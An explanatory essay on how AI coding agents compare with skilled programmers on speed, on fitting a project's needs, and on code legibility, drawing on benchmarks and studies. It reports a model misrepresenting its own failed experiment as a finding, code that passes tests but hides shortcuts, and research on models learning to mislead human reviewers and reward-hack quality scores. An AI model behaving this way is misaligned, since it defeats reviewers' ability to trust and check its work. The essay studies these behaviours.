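GPT-5 ranks seventh on GSO but second on SWE-fficiency. Nine of the 28 pairs of models are in opposite orders on the two benchmarks. Changing the minimum ratio changes the rank of six of the eight models, even though the programs stay the same.

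A few tasks largely determine each model's official SWE-fficiency score. Each model's ten worst tasks account for 58.5% to 82.8% of the sum in the scoring formula. For Opus 4.5, a single task with a ratio of 0.00134 accounts for a third of that sum. Without that task, the model's score would rise from 0.225 to about 0.34.

Which version of the score matters more depends on how the agent is used. A company that lets an agent change important code without review should worry about its worst results, which the official score reflects. An engineer who tests each change and discards the bad ones cares more about the typical result. By April 2026, the best models matched the experts on that measure, with median ratios of 1.006 for Opus 4.6 and 1.004 for GPT-5.2.

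### The best of ten

Chen and colleagues also compared ten public AI submissions for each of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that had stayed valid on every machine. On 384 tasks (85%), at least one submission matched or beat the expert, and on all but one of the 450, at least one made the program faster. On the 66 tasks where none matched the expert, the best submission typically reached 85% of the expert's speedup on GSO and 88% on SWE-fficiency.

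That 85% is much higher than any single model's success rate because Chen and colleagues picked the best of ten submissions for each task after seeing all the results. The submissions used the same kind of agent software with different models. If ten models each matched the expert on a fifth of the tasks, and their successes were unrelated, at least one would match the expert on 89% of the tasks.

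Ten attempts by the same model usually help less, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. In the original GSO tests, ten attempts raised the success rates of o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from under 5% to about 15%. Several short attempts were a better use of computing power than one long one. o4-mini solved 8.8% of the tasks with eight attempts of 50 steps each, but only 2.0% with one attempt of 400 steps.

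For performance work, taking the best of ten attempts is often practical. A company can run ten agents, time their programs and keep the fastest one that passes its tests, without anyone reading the other nine. AlphaEvolve gets the same advantage from its evaluator. But a program that skips part of the work is also likely to be the fastest, so choosing by speed favors any hack that the tests miss. The method is also harder to use in projects whose maintainers review every change by hand. Ma and colleagues gave each model a single attempt partly because maintainers can't be expected to review several versions of every change.

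### Whole applications

The GSO and SWE-fficiency results for the eight models above are several months old. *Accelerate Bench*, from November 2026, has newer results. Its 32 tasks are based on problems from supercomputing competitions, and most use complete scientific programs, such as simulators of molecules or of air flowing over a wing. An agent has eight hours to change the algorithm, the code and the way the program is compiled, and it can test its work any number of times. The final timing uses different and often larger inputs than the public examples, so a shortcut that suits only those examples adds little to the score.

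The score is the average share of running time saved. A correct program that runs twice as fast scores 50%, and a wrong or slower one scores 0%.

| Agent's model | Running time saved | Tasks at least twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 23 of 32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 22 of 32 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.2% | 16 of 32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.2% | 17 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.5% | 13 of 32 |
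| Grok 4.6 | 33.9% | 11 of 32 |

Opus 5.5 lost points because its provider's safety system stopped three of its runs. On the other 29 tasks it saved 65.6%. Across all 16 agents that Liu and colleagues tested, 92% of the final programs were correct. The agents differed much more in how much they sped the programs up than in how often their programs were correct.

Liu and colleagues measured each speedup against the program the agent started with, and some of those programs were better tuned than others. They did not include a human expert for comparison, so a saving of 67% could be more or less than a specialist would manage in eight hours.

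The benchmark shows why speeding up a whole program is harder than speeding up one function. Liu and colleagues turned individual changes on and off in programs that several older agents had written. In a quantum circuit simulator, one change delayed the loading of some large libraries. On its own, it made the program only 1.01 times as fast, because the program still loaded the libraries later. Once another change had removed the need for them on most inputs, the same delay made the program 6.4 times as fast. An engineer who tried the changes one at a time might have discarded the delay.

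The settings can matter as much as the code. GROMACS, which simulates molecules, ran 2.12 times as fast with one combination of settings and 0.29 times as fast with another, from identical source code. An agent's fluid-simulation program took 11 minutes when it tried to use all 192 processors it detected, and 1.5 seconds when limited to four. In another program, an agent improved a routine, then noticed that the machine code had not changed because the program used a different routine for the same job, so it moved the improvement to that routine. These problems show up only when the agent runs the program, so they suit a machine that can run it hundreds of times.

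## Fitting the task and the project

Measuring which of two correct programs is faster is easier than judging which one better suits its users and the project it will be part of. Many people who expect skilled programmers to keep an advantage over AI expect them to keep it in fitting software to its users and project, because they think the hard part of software is deciding what it should do.

### Brooks's argument

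Fred Brooks had managed the development of a large IBM operating system before he wrote the classic 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet". The essay separates accidental difficulties, which come from the tools, from essential ones, which come from the problem. Having to reserve and release memory by hand is an accidental difficulty, because some languages do it automatically. An office that wants to stop sending two catalogues to one person has an essential difficulty, because it must decide when two names belong to the same customer, which is equally hard in Python and in C.

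If a share *a* of the work is accidental and a new tool removes all of it, the work goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. A tenfold gain therefore requires at least nine-tenths of the work to be accidental. Brooks doubted that it was, and predicted that no single invention would bring such a gain within a decade. *Let's talk about LLMs*, an April 2026 essay by a web developer, applies this argument to language models, citing Brooks's rule of thumb that coding takes about a sixth of the time on a software task. By that rule, a tool that wrote all the code instantly would make the work only 1.2 times as fast.

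The rule is old, and it gives half of the time to testing, which coding agents also do. If coding and testing both took no time, the work would go three times as fast. The rule limits how much time a machine can save by writing code quickly, but a machine that was good at working out what to build would not face the same limit.

### Needs that nobody wrote down

Guessing what to build can lead to wasted work. Berry, in *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software*, describes a boss who tells the programmers to start coding while the boss finds out what the customer wants. Many of Berry's students at the University of Waterloo have worked for such a boss, and none has reported that the team could keep all its early code.

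Berry concludes from published estimates that correcting a mistaken requirement during coding costs about ten times as much as programming it correctly from the start. If the early code cost *C* and a tenth of it has to change, the corrections cost 10 × 0.1 × *C* = *C*, so starting early doubles the total cost. Berry suspects that code from a language model costs even more to correct, because the people correcting it have never seen it, but presents this as an untested hypothesis. It dates from 2023, when reports suggested that about a quarter of ChatGPT's code was wrong.

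The tenfold figure also reflects the cost of human labor. Berry advises throwing away a program built on the wrong requirements and starting again, but managers refuse because they have paid so much for the code. They may be more willing if an agent can write the next version for a few dollars.

Experienced staff know about some needs that others don't. Suppose a hospital's database has a field called "fax number", and the staff began using it for pager numbers years ago. A newcomer who deletes all the invalid fax numbers will leave the hospital unable to page its on-call doctors. The code contains no warning about this, and the person who asked for the cleanup may not know about it either.

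Sometimes this knowledge is recorded in old tests. *Let's talk about LLMs* discusses Cloudflare's use of AI agents to rebuild Next.js, a popular toolkit for websites. The first public version could not run even the default application and apparently had many security holes. The developers had listed the features they wanted and copied the matching tests, but they missed some of the odd tests the original project had accumulated over the years, including one that checks whether a security step fails safely.

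Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built on private code from real companies. In one task, every invoice goes out without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some use an outside tax service, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt everywhere. The agent gets these rules in one dense paragraph and must work out from the code how each business is set up. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its runs.

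That score represents 31 successes in 80 runs, eight on each of only ten tasks. Specific Labs also requires that anything its tests check be stated or reasonably discoverable. This is fair to the models, but it excludes cases like the hospital's fax field, where experienced staff would have their biggest advantage.

### How a machine could find out

Optimists reply that an agent can learn what people need by asking them, or by reading every bug report, rejected change and old discussion in a project, which no new employee has time to do. In the catalogue office, a folder of complaints about duplicate copies would reveal the problem with "Ann Lee" and "ann lee". An agent can also build three versions and let people try them, which helps because many users recognize what they want more easily than they can describe it.

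AI might even fit code to a task better than a skilled programmer would, because custom code is becoming cheap. Most software serves thousands of customers, so each of them puts up with features made for somebody else. A piano teacher, for example, might charge by the half-term, give siblings a discount and not bill for lessons missed because of snow. Hiring a programmer to write an invoicing program for this teacher would cost too much, but an agent might write one for the price of lunch, and it would only have to work better than the spreadsheet the teacher would otherwise use.

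The teacher will notice a wrong invoice, but probably won't notice that the program stores pupils' addresses insecurely. Similarly, an agent can only ask about a problem it suspects, and the hospital's fax field looks like an ordinary field with bad data.

Benchmarks can't settle this argument yet, because they usually give an agent a written task and no one to ask about it. They do test whether the agent can infer a project's needs from the code.

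### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR published a study of whether maintainers would accept AI changes that pass the tests. METR recruited four maintainers from three Python projects in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bug reports. They reviewed 296 pull requests written by five models, from an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of them had passed the benchmark's tests.

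The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they would in real life, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They either accepted each one or requested changes and gave their main reason. METR made two decisions that favored the models. It told the maintainers not to insist on new tests, since the models had not been set up to write proper ones, and it removed stray debugging files.

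Maintainers are not perfectly consistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human changes, which the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, and METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline. For example, if a model passes the tests on 70% of the bugs and maintainers would merge its changes for 31% of the bugs, its adjusted acceptance rate is 31/68, or about 46%, which is 24 points below its test score.

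The average gap in the study was also about 24 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, it was 35 points. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for their inconsistency.

Some changes were rejected for poor quality, because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the bug. Part of the gap therefore comes from errors that the tests missed. The faults became less serious in later models. Claude Opus 4 got only a few more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due only to quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

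METR does not claim that models cannot satisfy maintainers. Each model had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, while human contributors usually revise their work. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems. The human changes had already gone through the projects' own review, so the study mostly compares AI first drafts with human final drafts. All five models are also now more than a year old.

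Test scores also seemed to be rising 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rates, but METR considers this weak evidence. When it counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, so there may be no difference.

The bugs in the March study were small, and the human fixes averaged about 17 lines. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier study of one model on 18 tasks, the human solutions averaged more than 500 lines. A longer change gives an agent more chances to ignore a convention, so the gap might be wider for work of that size.

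### How FrontierCode grades a change

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, because the agent is supposed to infer what the maintainer wants. The agent also gets the project's usual guidelines on testing and style.

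FrontierCode then checks the change in several ways:

- Prepared tests check that it works and breaks nothing else. If a valid solution uses a different function name, a language model can adapt the tests to it.
- The agent's own tests run on the old code, where they have to fail, like the fail-to-pass tests in SWE-bench.
- Limits on the number of files and lines catch changes that stray beyond the task.
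- A language model reads the change and judges whether it is readable and follows the project's conventions.

The maintainer marks some of these criteria as blockers, meaning that failing one would stop a merge. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, even if it meets every other criterion. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

One task comes from a C++ project that prints warnings in many places. The agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()`, which adds the word "warning:" and sends the message to standard error, the channel that programs use for error messages. It then has to use the function for warnings throughout the code. For a warning of two lines, the maintainer wants something like this:

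```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is risky.\n"
              << "Make a backup first.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the equivalent of this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is risky.\n";
std::cerr << "Make a backup first.\n";
```

In C++, `std::cerr` is standard error, so both versions print the same text in the same place. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write warnings to a file, the maintainer's version will write the whole message there, while Opus 4.8's will write only the first line there and still print the second on the screen. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the change scored zero.

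The objection is reasonable, since the task was meant to put all warnings under the control of one function. But the score of zero is harsher than real life, where a human reviewer would probably leave a comment and the author would fix the problem in a few minutes.

### FrontierCode scores

Version 1.0, from June 2026, has 150 tasks. Opus 4.8 had the best scores, with 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50.

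Version 1.1 has different rules for internet use. Epoch AI explains that it gives zero to runs that consult sources containing the solution but permits legitimate use of the web. Its scores therefore shouldn't be read as a continuation of the June ones. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version and listed scores on both:

| Model | Score on 2.0 | Points lost since 1.1 | Score on 1.1 |
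|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 9.1 | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 10.5 | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 19.0 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 21.2 | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 26.5 | 44.2% |

These scores predate Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on November 9.

The human solutions in version 2.0 change 89% more lines on average than those in 1.1, and the tasks have more blockers. Many of the new criteria test thoroughness. For instance, a task description may mention a bug in one part of the code when a neighboring part has the same bug, and a thorough agent fixes both. Fixing both is closer to correctness than to taste, and most users would want it without thinking to ask. The two leading models lost about 10 points between the versions, while Kimi K3 lost more than 26. Models that perform similarly on well-described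 work can evidently differ a lot in how much they infer.

Cognition gives no human score, so the 45.5% score could be better or worse than a skilled outsider's. The original human changes might not get full marks either. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the one the project merged, partly because Cognition's checks kept finding subtle errors in the merged code. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the project.

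Cognition sells a coding agent, so an outside check is useful. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* includes a separate implementation of FrontierCode 2.0, with 132 tasks and three attempts at each.

### Working and tasteful solutions

Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench reports two scores for the same work. A solution is "basic" if it passes tests of the program's behavior, and "tasteful" if it also satisfies AI judges that check for needless code and departures from the project's practices.

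The split changed the ranking of models. Ehrenberg (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* that in early July, GPT-5.5 led on basic solutions with 56.8% but scored only 15.9% on tasteful ones. Claude Fable 5 was 10 points behind on basic solutions and 13 points ahead on tasteful ones. Someone choosing between them by test results alone would have picked GPT-5.5, whose code needed more cleaning up.

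By the end of the month, newer models had improved on both scores. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, reports that Claude Opus 5 led on basic solutions with 62.1%, and that Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 34.7% on tasteful ones. On the leaderboard's 95 tasks, Opus 5 therefore produced about 59 working solutions, of which 33 were tasteful. The judges turned down the other 44%, close to the half that METR's maintainers rejected. The two figures come from different tasks and kinds of judges, but both suggest that much of the code that passes tests still doesn't fit the project.

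The three tied models succeeded on different tasks. Only 13 tasks had a tasteful solution from all three, but 55 (58%) had one from at least one of them. This supports the idea that building several versions helps, as it did in the speed tests. The output of the three models cost between $1 and $3 per task, so running all of them is affordable. Choosing the best version is difficult because judging taste requires reading the code, whereas a timer can pick the fastest program. Ehrenberg used a panel of two language models as judges, after checking that their opinions were similar to those of human experts.

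### A rewrite judged against two engineers

The results so far come mostly from changes to code whose design was already settled. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) has models redesign a large part of a real product called Proof, an online editor where several people can work on the same document. Proof kept crashing and duplicating documents because different parts of the program held their own copies of the text, and each could overwrite the others. A good rewrite would make one copy authoritative, send every edit through it and delete the old code that this replaces.

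The request was as vague as many real ones. It described the program as "vibecoded slop", meaning careless AI-written code, and asked what the system would look like if the developers started over. Every scored the rewrites out of 100. Half of the points were for simplifying the system and proving that it still worked.

| Author of the rewrite | Score |
|---|---|
| Human senior engineers | 89 and 96 |
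| Claude Fable 5 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63 |
| GPT-5.5, following a plan by Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.5 |

Fable 5 earned 24 of the 25 points for simplification. It lost the most points, four out of 17, for leaving unfinished pieces or old ways of changing a document.

This is the best evidence that a model can match senior engineers on a job that depends on judgment, but it covers only one job, with one selected run per model. After the shared opening request, a person gave each model different follow-up instructions. Every also used the two human rewrites to calibrate its scoring, so those rewrites were likely to score well. The scores aren't precise enough to rank Fable 5 against the two engineers. Two AI graders gave the same Opus 4.7 rewrite 29 and 38 points, a bigger difference than the one between Fable 5 and either engineer.

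### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its employees' regular tasks, from data analysis and graphic design to planning research. Only some of this work is programming. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the models' work as they would a colleague's. In October, the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the grading criteria on average.

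Code that meets 65% of a task's criteria still fails the task, because a person has to find and fix the rest. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. The code did what it was written to do, but the experiment was useless for its purpose.

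The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. Hong and colleagues had to drop one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. This is a big change from February, when one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand over a set of tasks, including rebuilding an interactive web page, and the AI failed them all. According to Epoch AI, Ho counted a task as complete only if the result was good enough to use in practice.

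In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including newer ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

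Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. If the same is true of code, an agent that builds several versions can't be relied on to choose the best one, and users will have to try them.

### Is house style a fair standard?

Most of these comparisons are based on what the project's own people consider good code. One practical reason for this is that if a project has a function for reading dates and a contributor writes another, somebody will eventually fix a bug in one and forget the other. Skilled programmers learn a project's conventions when they join to avoid such problems, so following those conventions is part of the skill the benchmarks are meant to measure.

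But some conventions are only habits, and maintainers don't apply them consistently. METR's reviewers turned down about a third of the human changes that their own projects had merged. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that designing a scoring guide is "inherently subjective", since a maintainer has to decide which faults are blockers and how much the others count. METR adds that standards may change as agents write and review more of the code. An agent that fails today for ignoring a convention might pass later if the project drops that convention.

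A fault matters more when the reviewer can say what problem it will cause. The maintainer in the warning-log task could do that, and so could one who finds the same bug left in a neighboring function. A maintainer who merely prefers a different layout can't, and losing points for layout doesn't show that a model programs worse than a person. Scores that combine both kinds of fault can understate how useful the code is.

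Cognition's most discerning developers try each new model for a day of real work and see whether they would keep the code. The company doesn't choose models by benchmark scores, and Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* quotes its Silas Alberti as saying "we trust no eval". The trial tests the model on needs that nobody thought to put in a scoring guide, but only the needs of Cognition's developers.

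In a fairer comparison with skilled programmers, an agent and an experienced programmer new to the project would have the same people to question and the same chance to revise. Maintainers would then review both changes without knowing who wrote them. METR's study used blind review, but the models could not ask anyone questions or submit a second draft.

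## Why better code might be harder to read

Before maintainers can judge whether a change fits their project, they have to understand it. That could become harder as AI gets better at programming, for four separate reasons:

- Making a program fast can remove the structure that helps people follow it.
- Training rewards models for passing tests, and may never reward them for clear code.
- A machine may keep track of more detail than a person can, and so have less use for short functions and descriptive names.
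- Agents can write more code than people have time to read, and nobody may remember why it is the way it is.

Some of these problems are older than AI, and developers can avoid others by training their models differently.

### The inverse square root in *Quake III*

A clear program usually follows the order in which a person would explain the task, but a program can run faster if its steps are arranged to suit the processor. Massalin's four-instruction sign function came from a machine search, but people also write fast code that is hard to read. The best-known example is in *Quake III Arena*, a video game from 1999.

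To light a scene, the game has to calculate 1/√*x* a great many times a second. Anyone can read the obvious program, `1 / sqrt(x)`. The game used this one instead, shown here slightly shortened and without its comments:

```c
float Q_rsqrt(float number) {
    float x2 = number * 0.5F;
    float y = number;
    long i = *(long *)&y;
    i = 0x5f3759df - (i >> 1);
    y = *(float *)&i;
    return y * (1.5F - x2 * y * y);
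}
```

The trick depends on how computers store fractions. They write a positive number as *x* = 2^*e* × (1 + *m*), with *m* between 0 and 1, and store *e* + 127 in one group of bits and *m* in the 23 bits after it. The third line of the function reads all these bits as if they were a single whole number, *I*, which comes to

*I* = 2²³ × (*e* + 127 + *m*)

The logarithm of *x* to base 2 is *e* + log₂(1 + *m*), and log₂(1 + *m*) is always close to *m*. So *I*/2²³ − 127, which equals *e* + *m*, is roughly the logarithm of *x*, and the program gets it without calculating a logarithm.

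Logarithms make the rest easy, because the logarithm of 1/√*x* is minus half the logarithm of *x*. If *J* is the whole number that stands for the answer, then *J*/2²³ − 127 ≈ −½ × (*I*/2²³ − 127), which rearranges to

*J* ≈ 1,598,029,824 − *I*/2

The fourth line does this subtraction. `i >> 1` halves *I*. `0x5f3759df` is 1,597,463,007, which is slightly less than the figure above to allow for the gap between *m* and log₂(1 + *m*). The program then reads the result as a fraction again, and the last line improves it with one step of Newton's method, a standard way to refine a guess.

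For *x* = 0.15625, *I* is 1,042,284,544. Subtracting half of it from the constant leaves 1,076,320,735, which the computer reads as about 2.615. The right answer is about 2.530, so the guess is 3.4% too high. The last line brings it to 2.525, an error of 0.17%.

This was about four times as fast as taking the square root and dividing, but so obscure that programmers argued for years about who had written it. The comment beside the constant in the game's source code is a profane question that doesn't explain the value. Greg Walsh, who had devised the constant in the late 1980s, came forward in 2006, but how the exact value was chosen is still unclear.

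A person wrote this function, so it is obscure because it was optimized, not because a machine wrote it. Processors later gained an instruction that does the same job more accurately and faster, taking 0.85 nanoseconds in a 2009 test compared with 3.54 for the old trick. On many newer systems, the C type `long` holds 64 bits instead of 32, so the function can give wrong answers. A programmer has to understand the trick to know that it is now safe to delete.

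The damage is limited, though, because the strange code is only a few lines inside a named function. Programmers can use the function without reading those lines, and a good comment could explain them. Faster code can also be easier to read. Python's one-line check for duplicates, for example, is plainer than the slower method of comparing every pair. Human engineers tend to tune only the bottleneck because tuning is slow work. An agent that can tune every function with little effort might do so, which would spread obscure code throughout the program.

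### Training for correct answers

When a model is rewarded for passing tests, a clear program and a muddled one that both pass earn the same reward. The clearest demonstration of how this kind of training can affect legibility comes from mathematics. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) further trained an OpenAI model that had learned from human-written mathematics, using school problems and rewarding only correct final answers. The model solved more problems, but its written solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible.

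The researchers then gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The contractors reliably judged the original model's solutions, but they became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on. They had the most trouble with questions the model often got wrong, which are the ones most worth checking.

Language models learn from human code, so they start out with human habits such as naming variables and writing comments. This experiment suggests that they can lose those habits. The solutions became unreadable even though Kirchner and colleagues included a small penalty for drifting away from the original model.

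They also tested a remedy, called a prover-verifier game, in which a large model (the prover) has to convince a much smaller one (the verifier). Each round has two steps:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong ones that the verifier finds convincing.

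The sneaky role keeps the verifier from accepting a solution just because it looks tidy. Ideally, the helpful prover always writes correct solutions, the verifier always accepts them, and no prover of the same kind can write a wrong solution that the verifier accepts. To get close to this, the helpful prover has to write in a way that would expose any mistake.

The method worked on both people and the small model. By the last round, the contractors could check the helpful prover's solutions as well as they had checked the original model's, and the prover solved many more problems than the original. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the scores at about 60% for the prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

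The game worked with verifiers trained with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. If so, having one strong model review another's code may do little to keep the code readable for people.

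Kim and Lee tried to make solutions easier to check without losing accuracy by splitting the job between two models. They trained one model, the solver, only to be correct, and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work so that it is easy to check while keeping the same answer. The solver got 57.0% of a set of school problems right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were right. A model trained with their version of the original game got 22.3%. They used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

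Splitting the job would be harder for code. It is easy to check whether the translator kept the one final answer to a school problem, but a program has an answer for every possible input, and the translator would have to keep them all. If the readable version were slower, a company would probably run the fast one, and its programmers would be reading a different program from the one in use.

### Programs that mislead their reviewers

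The closest experiment on code is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. The researchers observed that people judging programs typically wrote two or three simple tests. To imitate these judges, they rewarded a small coding model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem.

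Ten students with Python experience then judged programs written before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code. The later programs were hardly more correct, but the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of them. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, even though they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote more tests.

The programs had also become harder to read. The incorrect ones had more branches and nested loops, and fewer helper functions, which are the short named pieces that a programmer splits a task into. Students could find the faulty function by reading if the program was clearly organized, but when it was tangled they resorted to their own tests, and the model had become good at passing tests of that kind.

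Using too few tests seems to have caused much of the harm. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing the full sets of tests, which averaged 34 per problem, its wrong programs misled people far less often. The result is a reason for caution about training on too few tests more than about all training on tests, and it comes from a model that is very weak by today's standards.

### Rewarding readable code

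Developers can reward readable style too, as OpenAI and Cursor have done. But a readability score is open to reward hacking, just as a speed score is. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and found cases where models trained on a single automatic quality score learned to write trivial programs. A nearly empty program can score well because it has no long functions or confusing names, even though it does nothing useful.

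The reward can also distort how a model reviews code. OpenAI says on its alignment blog that it treats training a reviewer for human users as a separate task from checking a model's output during training. A model trained to score well with one checker may become overcautious or adopt a style that annoys people.

Asking for good code is easier than retraining a model, but it may not help much. Kadam tested several models with instructions to write high-quality code. When the models had one attempt, every model's code had more maintainability problems with the instructions than without them, as counted by a static analyzer, a tool that looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. It worked better to have a model write several programs and keep the one that scored best on a mix of checks. Kadam compared this method with 66 published techniques, and only one clearly beat it, about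 as many as chance would produce.

In *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, Gao, He and colleagues (2026) change the model's internal activity while it writes code. From a few dozen examples, they find a direction in that activity for each of three qualities: more comments, better names and simpler branching. They then push the activity along these directions as far as a user wants, without retraining the model. Pushing harder can make the code less correct, so they calculate a limit on that loss. An adjustable setting suits the problem because readers disagree about what makes code readable. In one of their examples, code revised to satisfy three users still doesn't satisfy a fourth, who wants a formal description at the top.

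So far, the loss of legibility that Kirchner and colleagues saw in mathematics has not become the main pattern in programming. Kadam compared thirteen current models and found that the more capable ones wrote more maintainable code, at least by automated measures. Results are worse when agents keep extending their own programs. On SlopCodeBench, a benchmark of such work that Kadam cites, the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as code from 473 human projects. Instructions about quality improved the agents' initial code, but it then got worse at the same rate.

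### Whether machines need clean code

In a July 2026 post on the ploeh blog, the programmer Mark Seemann argues that the usual rules of good code exist because human memory is limited. Programmers keep functions short and names descriptive because they can only think about a few things at once. If people stopped reading code, those rules might stop mattering.

Seemann gives the example of duplicated code. If the same calculation appears in thirty places, a person who corrects it will probably miss a few. A machine that reliably found all thirty could change them together, and the duplication would do no harm. Seemann calls much of this speculation, and thinks machines may have limits of their own. Code that is badly organized for a machine might then be slow and expensive to change, for reasons people can't understand well enough to fix.

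Two experiments have tested whether today's models, like people, work better with clean code. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) used CodeHealth, a score based on features that make code hard for people to follow, such as deep nesting, to rate 5,000 short Python programs from programming contests. They then asked models to tidy up the programs without changing what the programs did. Five medium-sized models broke the healthy programs 15% to 30% less often than the unhealthy ones. The best of the five broke 19% of the healthy programs and 28% of the unhealthy ones.

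The effect was less clear for the stronger systems, which the team tested on only 1,000 programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 13% of the healthy programs and 16% of the unhealthy ones, and Claude Code broke 4% and 5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Sonnet's results are consistent with no benefit, but also with a larger benefit than any of the smaller models got. Claude Code also made more cautious edits, often changing little besides names and spacing.

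Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, compared clean and messy versions of six whole projects. The two versions of each project behaved the same, but a static analyzer found more problems in the messy one. For three projects, an agent made clean code messy by copying logic and merging helper functions. For the other three, it cleaned up code that was already messy. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version.

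| Measure | Clean version compared with messy version |
|---|---|
| Hidden tests passed | 91.3% compared with 92.1% |
| Tokens read | 7.1% fewer |
| Tokens written | 8.5% fewer |
| Returns to files the agent had already edited | 34% fewer |

The agent used slightly more tokens on messy code but was no less successful. The difference varied a lot, and of the 27 tasks where cleanliness could matter, the agent read fewer tokens in the clean version on 16 and more on the other 11.

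Two of the tasks show why. In one, the messy code had two functions of several hundred lines each, and the clean version split them into named helpers. The agent read 35% fewer tokens because it could search for the right name and go straight to it. In the other, the cleanup added helpers around a long function without simplifying the function itself, and the agent read 8% more tokens. Splitting up code helps an agent when it makes something easier to find, but otherwise it only gives the agent more places to look.

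Both papers come partly or wholly from companies that sell tools for measuring code quality, CodeScene and SonarSource. The companies presumably wanted to find that messy code makes agents fail, so the papers' results for the stronger systems are fairly believable.

Agents now work with a few files at a time rather than holding a whole program in view, and they find everything else by text search, according to *A Language For Agents* (Ronacher, 2026). They do better when a function's meaning is clear from the code nearby and its name is easy to search for, which also helps people. Trivedi and Schmitt cite an earlier study in which meaningless names lowered GPT-4o's accuracy at summarizing code from 87.3% to 58.7%. Good names help both people and models for now, but as models improve, what suits each is more likely to differ on duplication and long functions.

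### More code than people can read

Suppose a team can carefully read 2,000 lines of code a day, and its AI agents write 20,000. Nine-tenths of the code then goes unread, even if every line is clear. No change in a model's style can solve this, although shorter programs would help a little.

Ronacher expects some code to be seen only by machines, but thinks that understanding code becomes more important as the amount of it grows. When typing was the slow part of programming, languages let programmers leave things out. Now that code is quick to write, Ronacher suggests, extra lines may be worth having if they make a review less ambiguous. Those lines make each change easier to understand but increase the total amount of code.

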